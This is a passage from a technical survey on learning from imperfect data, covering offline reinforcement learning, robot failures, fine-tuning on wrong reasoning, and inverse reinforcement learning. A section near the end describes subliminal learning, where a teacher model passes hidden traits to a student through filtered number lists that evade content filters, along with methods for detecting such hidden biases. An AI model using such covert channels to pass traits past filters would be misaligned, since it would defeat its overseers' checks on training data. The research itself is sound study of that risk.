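- $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps over which rewards still count. A $\gamma$ of 0.99 gives $H = 100$.
- $C^*$ measures coverage. Let $d^*(s,a)$ be the share of its time that the best policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps discounted, and let $\mu(s,a)$ be the share of the data that shows this action in this state. $C^*$ is the smallest number for which $d^*(s,a) \leq C^*\mu(s,a)$ holds for every state and action.

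If the data come from the best policy, $C^*$ is 1. If the best policy opens a certain door in 10 percent of its steps and that action makes up only 1 percent of the data, $C^*$ is at least 10. If the data never include it, $C^*$ is infinite and both bounds are useless.

The first term for imitation does not contain $N$, so more data cannot reduce it. With $H = 100$ and $C^* = 1.01$, it equals $0.01 \times 100 / 2 = 0.5$, half of the maximum return of 1, although the data cover the best policy's behavior almost perfectly.

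This is an upper bound that allows for tasks in which one wrong step ruins the whole attempt. Imitation may lose far less than 0.5 on tasks where mistakes are harmless or easy to undo.

Both terms for offline learning shrink as the data grow. For a task with 1,000 states and $H = 100$, the formulas give the following limits on the shortfall.

| $C^*$ | Imitation, 10 million steps | Offline learning, 10 million steps | Imitation, 1 billion steps | Offline learning, 1 billion steps |
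|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 10 | above 1 | 0.42 | above 1 | 0.03 |

A limit above 1 is uninformative, because no policy can lose more than the maximum return. With perfect data, imitation has the better guarantee. Kumar and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better than imitation in the worst case with such data, because any method has to guess in states that the expert never visited.

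The comparison changes if the expert is slightly noisy. A recording of perfect driving has no examples of returning to the lane for an imitator to follow when it drifts. A recording of noisy driving includes small departures and their results. Kumar and colleagues show that if such data cover the situations and actions that the best policy meets reasonably often, the bound for offline learning grows only with the square root of the task length $H$, while the bound for imitation grows in proportion to $H$, even with expert data. Making a task 100 times longer would then multiply the offline learning bound by 10 and the imitation bound by 100.

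### When noisy data beat expert data

Kumar and colleagues tested this on simulated robot arms. A script served as the expert, and a noisier version of it produced a data set of the same size that included failed attempts. The offline method was conservative Q-learning (CQL), which builds pessimism into its value estimates. The table shows how often each trained policy completed the task.

| Task | Imitation, expert data | CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
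|---|---|---|---|
| Open, grasp | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open, grasp | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

Changing only the method helped much less, so most of the improvement came from the noisy data. On seven Atari games, CQL with noisy data also did significantly better than imitation of an expert. This use of noise needs recorded rewards, which D-REX does not need.

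The advantage of CQL on expert data depended on careful tuning. Without it, CQL completed the three tasks 22.8, 20.0 and 12.3 percent of the time, worse than imitation on two of them. Imitation also did better in some comparisons after tuning. When a simulated hand learned to open a door from human demonstrations, imitation scored 86.3 percent and tuned CQL 79.1 percent. In a large maze for a four-legged robot, imitation of an expert succeeded 4.8 percent of the time and CQL never succeeded.

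Kumar and colleagues suggest that the kind of task matters as well as the data. A robot arm can approach an object in many ways and still pick it up, but it has to be precise when it grasps the object. They call such moments critical states. If a task has few of them, the rewards help offline learning find an adequate action everywhere else, while imitation reproduces the expert's arbitrary choices along with the important ones. This advantage disappears when every step is critical, as it is on a cliff edge.

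Poor behavior can also be useful simply because of the situations it reaches. In *Offline Behavioral Data Selection*, Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026) used offline reinforcement learning to extract a good policy from recordings of mediocre behavior. They then replaced the recorded actions with the ones this policy would take and trained new policies to imitate the result. A random 1 to 5 percent of the relabeled data was enough to reach 90 percent of the performance from the full data.

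### Good behavior from wrong rewards

The argument so far assumes that the recorded rewards are correct, but Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that offline algorithms can often learn good behavior from incorrect ones. They replaced every reward in standard benchmark data with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the true reward multiplied by −1, then trained about 16,000 policies with five offline algorithms. Many policies behaved well, and some did better than policies trained on the true reward.

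The clearest case was the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to move forward quickly without falling. The table gives scores for ATAC, a pessimistic algorithm, on a scale where an expert scores about 100.

| Data | Imitation | True reward | Zero reward | Random reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mediocre policy | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, many different policies | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
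| Two-legged walker, mediocre policy | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| "Half-cheetah" runner, mediocre and expert policies | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

Li and colleagues use a small grid containing a key and some lava to explain the good results. The true reward was +1 for touching the key and −1 for touching the lava. The recording stopped early if the robot touched lava. Otherwise it continued until the time limit, and a robot that reached the key could stay there until the recording ended. The longest recordings therefore ended at the key.

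A pessimistic algorithm gives the lowest possible value to anything the data doesn't cover. The record ends when the agent walks into lava, so all the missing steps get that low value. Staying at the key never leads outside the record. When the reward is zero everywhere, this difference alone makes the key the best destination. The negated reward favors the lava, but the low value of the missing steps outweighs that reward. All three wrong rewards produced the same successful policy, whereas imitation failed.

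Li and colleagues call this tendency a "survival instinct". They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem of maximizing the recorded reward without ever leaving the states and actions in the data. Imitation lacks this protection, because an action that appears in the data can still lead, several steps later, to a state that doesn't.

Pessimism produces good behavior only when the data also have a favorable bias, meaning that any policy that stays within them for a long time happens to do the task well. The hopper data have this bias because a recording ends when the hopper falls, so longer recordings have higher scores. The half-cheetah recordings all last 1,000 steps, however good or bad the running. Staying within those data doesn't separate good running from bad, and wrong rewards cut the score roughly in half.

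Some choices in the experiments made success easier. Before training on wrong rewards, the researchers removed the final steps, in which the robot falls, from the hopper and walker data. The data then contained no falls, so pessimism discouraged falling. For most algorithms, they also chose one or two settings separately for each data set and reward by comparing true scores, which used a little information about the true reward. The algorithm mattered too. CQL scored 81.4 on the mediocre walker data with the true reward but only 2.0 with zero reward.

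### What the gaps in the data convey

In the lava grid, the correct information about the task comes from the decision to stop recording at the lava, since the wrong rewards contain none. Someone who wanted the robot to reach the lava would have collected different data, so the recordings pass the first section's test for carrying information about an intention. People can therefore convey what they want through what they leave out of a data set, even when its labels are useless.

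The same is true of tests on 15 simulated manipulation tasks. The researchers ended each successful attempt at the goal and marked its last state as final, which the algorithms treat as a place where the robot can stay forever. Failed attempts ran out of time after 500 steps. On the peg insertion task, imitation succeeded 58 percent of the time, ATAC with the true reward 82 percent, and ATAC with the negated reward 92 percent. Without the mark at the goal, all the recordings would have had the same length, and this favorable bias would generally have been missing.

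Trainers can use omissions deliberately. Li and colleagues took 16 data sets from a safety benchmark, deleted every step that broke a safety rule, and ran ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. One of these algorithms, ATAC, stayed within the safety limit on 9 of the 16 tasks. The best specialized safety methods from an earlier comparison did so on 7, although they were given the full data and the limit. But ATAC exceeded the limit by a factor of 2.8 to 6 on the four tasks that involved moving in a circle. When deletion works, nobody has to collect examples of harm. Li and colleagues mention medicine, where it would be unethical to injure patients to teach a model what to avoid.

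Li and colleagues also warn that offline learning can go wrong even with the correct reward if the bias in a data set conflicts with the user's intention. Suppose the doctors at one hospital never prescribed an effective drug to women. A pessimistic method would treat the drug as untried for women and avoid it, even if the reward measured patients' health better. They note that social biases of this kind are hard to correct by relabeling the data with a different reward.

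The best data set therefore depends on how much the trainers trust their rewards. Broad, varied data help when the rewards are accurate, as the coverage results suggest, but can do harm when the rewards are wrong, because they give the policy more ways to do the task badly while staying within the data. In the hopper's case, for instance, data from many policies gave the higher score with the true reward (101.5 against 84.8) but a much lower score with the negated reward (48.1 against 91.5).

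### Learning from failed robot attempts

*Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of training data for robots, reports that most collections consist mainly of successful expert demonstrations and that developers often discard failed attempts or label them only coarsely. Such data contain few of the errors that a robot trained on them will have to recover from.

One way to use failures is to collect a good set and a bad set and learn from both. Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, look for a policy that resembles the good set and differs from the bad one. Let $d$ be the share of time a policy spends in each combination of state and action, and let $d^G$ and $d^B$ be the same shares for the good and bad sets. Their method minimizes

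$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d \,\|\, d^G) - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d \,\|\, d^B),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad set. They prove that the problem keeps a convex shape, which makes it much easier to solve, as long as $\alpha$ is no greater than 1.

The formula gives more weight to behavior that is more common in the good set than in the bad one. Suppose the good drivers spend 50 percent of their time cruising, 40 percent on careful lane changes and 10 percent on abrupt ones, while the bad drivers spend 50, 10 and 40 percent. If a policy could mix these behaviors freely, the solution for $\alpha = 0.5$ would be proportional to $(d^G)^2/d^B$. Abrupt lane changes would fall to about 1 percent, but careful ones would rise to 75 percent, far above the good drivers' 40 percent. As with DPO, learning from the difference between two sets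 can exaggerate that difference. In practice, limits on what a car can do next would reduce the exaggeration.

Zheng, Marri and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Forward*, apply a similar contrast while the robot is acting. They train one component to generate the actions of successful attempts and another to generate those of the robot's own failed attempts. The robot builds each movement through several small refinements, and at each one the second component's prediction pushes the movement away from likely failure, by an amount that depends on the distance between the two predictions. The method raised success rates on both short and long tasks.

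However, a single label for a whole attempt doesn't distinguish its good actions from its bad ones. If a robot folds a shirt correctly for three minutes and then drops it, most of its actions were good. The survey recommends recording when a failure began, what caused it and whether the robot recovered.

In November 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence published a method that estimates this step by step. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, call it Recap. It works in rounds:

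1. The robot attempts a task many times, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. An expert may take over to correct a mistake.
2. A second model learns to predict, from the camera images, how many steps remain until success. Failed attempts get a large negative value.
3. This model scores each action by whether things went better or worse afterwards than it had predicted.
4. The robot's model trains on all the attempts, with the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" added to its input according to the score.
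5. At use, the input contains "Advantage: positive".

Suppose the robot grasps a shirt by the collar in 30 percent of attempts and by the hem in 70 percent. If 80 percent of the collar grasps but only 20 percent of the hem grasps are marked positive, then positive collar grasps make up 24 percent of all attempts and positive hem grasps make up 14 percent. Given "Advantage: positive", the model will therefore choose the collar about 63 percent of the time, and further rounds can raise that figure.

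Training a robot's model on its own attempts with Recap more than doubled its successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved its failure rate. In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier model often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no new demonstrations or corrections, it succeeded 97 percent of the time.

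These results don't isolate the value of the failures, because the robot also gained many new successes. A perfectly fitted model would choose the same actions if it trained only on the steps marked positive. The negative steps probably help by improving the parts of the model that are trained on all the data, and by teaching the second model to recognize when an attempt is going badly. The closest comparison supports this. When trained on the same attempts, a method that gives poor actions little weight reached a reasonable success rate but worked much more slowly.

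*Learning from Failure* (2026), a smaller project, reports an even larger gain. Its robot, trained to imitate an expert, initially succeeded in an average of 41.3 percent of attempts across five real tasks. The developers then used models trained on videos of people to work out corrections for the failed attempts. Success rose to 76.0 percent after one round and 85.3 percent after two. The failures helped because the models could supply better actions, which a record of failure alone does not contain.

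## The view that models learn the form of an example more than its content

On one view of fine-tuning, a language model learns mainly the form of an answer from its examples, because it learned most of the facts and skills it needs in pretraining. Even a wrong answer can show a model much of what its trainers want. Suppose someone answers the disease question by imagining 1,000 patients and counting the sick and healthy ones who test positive, but makes a mistake in the final division and writes "19 percent" instead of "9 percent". The example still shows that the answer should be a percentage, that the working comes first, and how to set up the calculation.

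Researchers use "form" and "structure" to mean anything from the marker in front of a final answer to the order of the steps in an argument. The evidence that models learn these features from examples is stronger for some than for others.

### Random labels in prompts

The view became prominent through work on prompts that contain a few solved examples, which a model can follow without any change to its parameters. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min and colleagues replaced the correct labels in such prompts with random ones and found that accuracy barely fell. The examples seemed to help mainly by showing what the inputs looked like, which labels were possible and how to lay out an answer.

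*Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023) found a limit to this. When the researchers consistently flipped the labels, for instance by marking good film reviews "negative" and bad ones "positive", large models tended to follow the flipped labels, while small ones kept to the usual meaning of the words. This is compatible with the finding on random labels, because a model that falls back on the usual meaning loses little accuracy when the labels contain no rule, but gets nearly every answer wrong by the new standard when they follow a flipped one.

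Recent papers agree that labels in a prompt can matter, but disagree about how easily models follow unusual ones. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) concludes that small models cannot flip their labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it tested, including some with fewer than 1.5 billion parameters, learned something from flipped examples. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because a model can improve on a flipped task without fully adopting the new rule. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model adopted flipped labels for financial news, but needed substantially more examples to do so than to take on a persona.

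Labels have more influence in fine-tuning than in prompting. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) compared the two on questions where the model had to answer "No" when "Yes" was correct, and vice versa. Prompting alone did very badly, and fine-tuning did much better. A model that overlooks bad labels in a prompt may still learn from them when fine-tuned.

### Reasoning that ends in a wrong answer

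Most of the recent evidence comes from fine-tuning on worked solutions, often called reasoning traces. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, took 4,618 long mathematics solutions from a reasoning model and damaged them in different ways. They trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version.

| Training solutions | Average score on four mathematics tests |
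|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Correct, with 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| Correct, with all digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Correct, with all reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| Correct, with all reasoning steps deleted | 49.5% |

Training on solutions with wrong final answers produced about two thirds of the gain from training on correct ones, while shuffling the steps removed the gain. Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a solution matters and that the content of its steps has minimal impact.

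The results with replaced digits suggest that content matters too. After random replacement of 70 percent of the digits, the correct digit still appears in about 37 percent of cases (some replacements happen to be right) and each wrong one in about 7 percent, so the errors can cancel out. With all digits replaced, every digit is equally common, and the trained model did far worse than the original, so it had evidently learned something from the content. The shuffling result is also ambiguous, because the order of the steps carries much of a solution's logic and so is not purely a matter of form.

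In *Shape of Thought* (December 2025), Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues compared wrong reasoning from a model with correct reasoning from people. They sampled 64 solutions to each training problem from Gemma-2-27B, a fairly strong open model, and built one set of solutions with right final answers and another with wrong ones. A third set contained correct solutions written by people. They then trained smaller models to imitate each set.

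On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Gemma-2-2B scored 29 percent after training on human solutions, 40 percent after training on the model's wrong solutions and 38 percent after training on its right ones. Llama-3.1-8B scored 39, 59 and 58 percent, in the same order. The model's solutions had a much smaller advantage over the human ones on the harder MATH problems, where Gemma-2-2B scored 17, 19 and 23 percent. The original Gemma-2-2B also scored 17 percent on MATH when given four solved examples in its prompt, so training on the human solutions worked no better than a short prompt.

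Chandra and colleagues read ten wrong-answer solutions from Gemma-2-27B and found only minor problems in six of them. They also found fundamental flaws in four of ten solutions with right answers. One of these four counted several course combinations twice and still arrived at the correct total of 9. Whether the final answer is correct is therefore a poor guide to whether the reasoning is sound, so these experiments do not show that a model can learn good reasoning from bad.

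Wrong solutions helped much less on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine three or four given numbers to reach a target. Gemma-2-2B solved 16 percent of the puzzles after training on wrong solutions and 36 percent after training on right ones. A single wrong operation makes a whole Countdown solution wrong, so the exact content matters more.

### Closeness to the model's own writing

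Even if the wrong solutions were mostly sound, that does not explain why training on them worked better than training on human solutions that were entirely correct. Chandra and colleagues suggest that a model learns more easily from text close to what it would write itself. At the start of training, the small model's average loss was 0.86 on the human solutions and about 0.58 on the synthetic ones, so it predicted the synthetic text better.

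They tested this by asking Gemma-2-27B to paraphrase the human solutions without adding details. Training on the paraphrases raised Gemma-2-2B from 17 to 20 percent on MATH and Gemma-2-9B from 30 to 37 percent, the 9B model's highest score with any training set. But the paraphrases were only slightly closer to the model's own writing. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, fell from 3.996 to 3.873. The paraphrases may also have helped by making steps clearer, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from being closer to the model's writing.

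A second test varied the quality of the reasoning while keeping closeness nearly constant. The researchers asked Gemma-2-27B for completely flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with its solutions that reached the right answer. The starting loss stayed between 0.55 and 0.59 for every mixture, but Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on MATH fell steadily as the share of flawed solutions grew.

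| Share of completely flawed solutions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

The original model scored 12 percent without examples in its prompt, so training on flawed solutions alone made it worse, even though their style and layout were familiar. Familiarity may explain why a model learns more from one set of sound solutions than from another, but it did not make the flawed ones useful.

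*Hint Tuning* (May 2026) offers weaker evidence on both points. Fan, Li and colleagues wanted to shorten the answers of reasoning models, so they trained a model on 1,000 of its own solutions, many of them cut short. Training on the full set, including solutions with wrong final answers, gave better results than training on only the 421 correct ones. The scores were 50.0 against 43.3 percent on one competition test and 53.3 against 33.3 percent on another. Each test has only 30 problems, so these gaps amount to two problems and six. The sets also differed in more than correctness, since the full set was more than twice as large and filtering had mainly removed long solutions to hard problems. The original model had scored 73.3 percent on the first test, so both versions of the training lowered its score there.

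The model also did worse, scoring 43.3 and 26.7 percent, when Fan and colleagues replaced its own solutions with ones from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. This fits the closeness explanation, but with a different set of 1,000 external solutions the model scored 46.6 and 50.0 percent, close to its result with its own solutions.

### Wrong reasoning with right answers

The experiments so far mostly paired wrong final answers with partly sound reasoning. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues at Arizona State University tried the opposite combination in *Beyond Semantics* (2025). They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each example contained a maze, a log of the steps a standard search algorithm took to solve it, and a correct path. In one version, they gave every maze the log from a different maze.

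Models trained on paths alone solved 10.0 percent of new mazes. Those trained with the correct logs solved 79.9 percent, and those trained with swapped logs solved 83.3 percent. On a second type of maze, models trained with swapped logs solved 89.1 percent, compared with 56.2 percent for those trained with correct logs. These models had no pretraining, so they could not already have known how to solve mazes. Writing a log, even an irrelevant one, may help by giving a model more computation before it has to choose a path.

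When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the logs, accuracy fell, but it recovered as the share of swapped logs approached 100 percent. They conclude that consistency matters more than meaning. A model can learn to ignore logs that are always irrelevant, but it has more difficulty when logs are sometimes useful.

Language models gave less consistent results. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, trained models on questions about short texts. Each example's reasoning named the type of question and quoted the relevant facts. Another version of the examples gave the wrong type and the wrong facts but kept the correct final answer. The table shows the share of test questions each model then answered correctly.

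| Question set and model | No reasoning | Correct reasoning | Wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

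Correct reasoning beat wrong reasoning in four of the seven comparisons, but correct reasoning did worse than no reasoning in five of the seven. When correct reasoning doesn't help on a task, making it wrong can't remove much benefit, so these results are weak evidence that models ignore content. Reasoning helped most clearly for Qwen3-1.7B on MARCO, and wrong reasoning still brought most of that gain, which does support the view.

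In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (November 2026), Misra, Vinod and Dai varied errors in the reasoning and errors in the final answer separately. To produce wrong reasoning, they inserted a realistic error, such as a wrong operator, into one equation of a school mathematics solution and carried its consequences through the later steps. They then trained OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, on combinations of right and wrong reasoning with right and wrong final answers. Right reasoning followed by a wrong answer did the most harm, followed by solutions with both parts wrong, and then by wrong reasoning with a right answer. The test scored only the final answer, which may explain part of this order. Pairing right reasoning with a wrong answer also teaches a model that its answer need not follow from its working.

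### Reinforcement learning after corrupted examples

Trainers often use imitation only as preparation for reinforcement learning. Misra and colleagues therefore trained each of their models further with GRPO, grading its attempts against the correct answers. They counted a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. Before GRPO, average accuracy was 43.6 percent with clean solutions and 13.8 percent when every solution was corrupted. After GRPO, it was about 60 percent in both cases. The worst of the 360 corrupted versions ended only 1.8 points below the clean one.

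Misra and colleagues then reduced the examples to little more than layout. One example gave 26 as the sum of 655 and 115, but had the question, working and answer each in the required place. A model that imitated eight such examples before reinforcement learning reached a final accuracy of 69.3 percent, compared with 60.7 percent after imitating thousands of correct solutions and 35.0 percent with no imitation. The researchers conclude that models learn form from imitation and reasoning from reinforcement learning.

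Part of this result comes from the strict scoring, which rejected any answer without the right marker in front of it. With 32 attempts at each problem, the model trained without imitation solved 80.1 percent, so it could already solve most of them some of the time. Eight correct examples in the same layout led to only 60.9 percent. The theory doesn't explain why false sums would work better than true ones, and the difference may be due to chance. The result also comes from only one small model and one set of easy problems.

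The rewards during reinforcement learning were accurate, so the model received correct information about the task at that stage. The experiment shows that trainers can repair the effects of bad examples when they have a good verifier, but it gives no reason to expect the same recovery when nobody can check the answers.

### When wrong reasoning does harm

Kabra, Jha and Reddy (2025), in *Reasoning Towards Fairness*, found a case where incorrect examples were very harmful. They collected a strong model's reasoning on general reading questions and trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the correct examples, the incorrect examples or all of them. They then tested the trained models on BBQ, a set of questions about short passages that checks whether a model answers with stereotypes. Some of the passages contain the answer. For the others, the model should reply that there isn't enough information.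 The table shows the scores for questions about nationality.

| Reasoning used in training | Passage contains the answer | Passage doesn't say |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 68.8% | 15.3% |
| Correct only | 94.5% | 80.4% |
| All | 82.3% | 57.3% |
| Incorrect only | 15.0% | 13.7% |

Training on incorrect cases alone cut the first score by more than 50 points, whereas wrong answers lowered scores by only about 3 points in the experiment by Li and colleagues. The type of task may explain some of the difference. A long mathematics solution with one error can still contain many correct steps, but a short piece of reasoning that picks the wrong fact from a passage gives the model little else to learn.

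The way Kabra and colleagues sorted the cases may also have contributed. They counted a case as correct only if the answer exactly matched the reference, so some "incorrect" cases could have had an acceptable answer in an unexpected format. A model that copied that format would then fail a similarly scored test because of the form of the examples.

Good form can also make bad content more harmful. The wrong advice that caused emergent misalignment had the layout and tone of sincere help.

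### Traits passed on through lists of numbers

Examples can also influence a model in ways that depend on neither their visible form nor their meaning. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed every output that contained anything other than numbers and trained a "student" model on the rest. When teacher and student had the same starting weights, the student often acquired the trait and might, for example, name cats when asked for its favorite animal.

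A short calculation suggests why the starting weights matter. Suppose the student has parameters $\theta_0$ and the teacher has $\theta_0 + \delta$, where the small change $\delta$ produces the trait. For a given prompt, let $J$ be the matrix that shows how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. A small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's parameters by $\eta J^\top J\delta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The part of this change that points toward the teacher is proportional to

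$$\delta^\top \left(\eta J^\top J \delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \geq 0.$$

This is never negative, whatever the prompt is about. Learning to match the teacher's numbers can therefore also move the student toward the teacher's preference for cats. If the two models start from different weights, $J\delta$ no longer describes the difference between them, so the argument fails. The calculation covers only one small step, and it applies less well when the teacher gets its trait from a prompt, as in many of these experiments.

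The effect is fragile in open models. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied it with LoRA, an efficient form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the model's weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. One student learned from a wolf-loving teacher's numbers under a prompt that called the student ChatGPT. It then mentioned wolves in 97.9 percent of its answers under the same prompt, but in only 0.9 percent when the prompt called it Qwen. Cloud and colleagues had found stronger and more consistent effects in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues could not check whether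 their explanation applies there.

A person reading the data would not notice the problem, because there is nothing wrong with a list such as "412, 533, 654". The trait shows only in how often the teacher chooses certain numbers compared with a model that lacks the trait. Ordinary text can carry similar traces. *Imprinting* (2026) compared responses from two versions of one model, one of them more willing to accept harm. The words on which they diverged included everyday ones such as "spread" and "hold", and did not form a recognizable vocabulary of safety or danger. A filter for dangerous content would miss these words, much as filtering suspicious pairs failed to remove sycophancy from Olmo 3.

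Comparing a whole data set with clean text works better for finding a hidden bias than inspecting single examples. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) studied data that still passed on a bias with every explicit reference to it removed. They converted each response into a vector representing its meaning, subtracted the vectors of clean responses, and looked for the topic closest to the difference. The method scored 0.83 at identifying the topic when they knew which model had written the data and 0.46 when they did not, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Different models seemed to express the same bias through different words.

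## The view that human mistakes are evidence of what people want

Someone who reaches for a cup and knocks it over still shows that they wanted the cup. A robot that imitates the movement will knock over cups, but one that infers the goal can look for a better way to pick up the cup. Researchers who infer preferences from behavior treat mistakes as evidence of the goal. This requires an assumption about how people go wrong, and a bad one can make the robot's estimate of what people want less accurate than it was before the robot observed anyone.

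### Inferring rewards from behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by starting with behavior and searching for a reward function that would explain it. This reward function can be more useful than a copy of the behavior, because a robot can pursue the same reward in a new place or with a different body.

*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey, explains that the same behavior can be optimal for many reward functions. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes any behavior optimal. Most researchers therefore add a second criterion for choosing among reward functions. In the popular maximum-entropy approach, the learner matches the demonstrator's average on certain features, such as distance from the curb, and otherwise keeps its behavior as random as possible to avoid further assumptions. In a predictable environment,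 the probability of a sequence of actions is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

The Boltzmann-rational model applies the same idea to single choices. A Boltzmann-rational person in situation $s$ chooses action $a$ with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a')\big)},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of the action to that person and $\beta$ is the rationality coefficient. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows they approach perfect choice. With two options and $\beta = 1$, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the Boltzmann assumption as standard in training language models on human preferences, usually with one fixed $\beta$ for all judgments.

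### What a small mistake reveals

Suppose a diner chooses between curry, soup and salad, and a learner is considering two sets of values the diner might have. Curry is worth 2 in both sets. Soup is worth 1 and salad 0 in the first set, and these two values are swapped in the second. The table shows how often a Boltzmann-rational diner with $\beta = 1$ would choose each meal under each set.

| Meal | Value, first set | Chosen, first set | Value, second set | Chosen, second set |
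|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | 2 | 66.5% | 2 | 66.5% |
| Soup | 1 | 24.5% | 0 | 9.0% |
| Salad | 0 | 9.0% | 1 | 24.5% |

A perfect chooser always orders curry, so the learner never finds out which set is right. The Boltzmann-rational diner sometimes orders something worse. Each soup order multiplies the odds of the first set by $24.5/9.0$, or about 2.7, and each salad order divides them by the same amount. If the first set is correct, 20 meals will typically include about five soups and two salads, which brings the odds to roughly 20 to 1.

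The mistakes are informative because, in the model, serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. They are uninformative at $\beta = 0$, because the diner then orders each meal equally often under either set of values. When $\beta$ is high, mistakes are too rare to be useful. At $\beta = 5$, for example, the diner orders soup less than 1 percent of the time.

This matters only when the curry, the diner's favorite meal, runs out and the learner has to order something else.

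*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about people who are still learning a task. If an observer knows only that a person's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks toward zero, the observer can in general infer only the preferred action in each situation, not how the person ranks the others. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can estimate the full reward function, with an error that depends on how often the person visited each situation. The paper also notes that this assumption is unrealistic, because a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to know the exact value of every option.

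### Biases that make behavior more informative

Real people also make systematic mistakes, such as planning only a few steps ahead. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) investigated whether these mistakes could help a learner too. The study used simulated people because an experimenter cannot assign a bias to a real person or look up that person's true reward function to check what the learner inferred.

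A perfect planner gives each state $s$ the value

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\,\big],$$

where $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s'$. Chan and colleagues created eight kinds of irrational planner by changing one part of this formula at a time.

| Bias | How the planner differs from a perfect one |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | Chooses better actions more often, but not always |
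| Illusion of control | Raises each probability to the power $n$ and rescales, so that likely outcomes seem almost certain when $n$ is large |
| Optimism or pessimism | Multiplies each outcome's probability by $\exp(\omega \times \text{value})$ and rescales, so that good outcomes seem likelier when $\omega$ is positive |
| Prospect bias | Responds weakly to increases in large gains and losses, and gives losses a separate weight $c$ |
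| Extremal | Cares about the best moment along the way instead of the total |
| Myopic discounting | Uses a lower $\gamma$, so later rewards count for less |
| Short horizon | Plans only $h$ steps ahead |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Discounts the near future steeply and the distant future gently |

The first tests used 20 small random worlds, each with ten states and two actions. Three states each gave one of four reward sizes, so there were 64 possible reward functions. The learner was given the planner's exact bias and 3, 15 or 30 steps of behavior, and it updated the probability of each reward function by Bayes' rule.

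Chan and colleagues measured the quality of the inference by its log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the learner assigns to the true reward function. Before seeing any behavior, the learner assigns each of the 64 functions a probability of 1/64, so its loss is 4.16. A learner certain of the right answer has a loss of zero.

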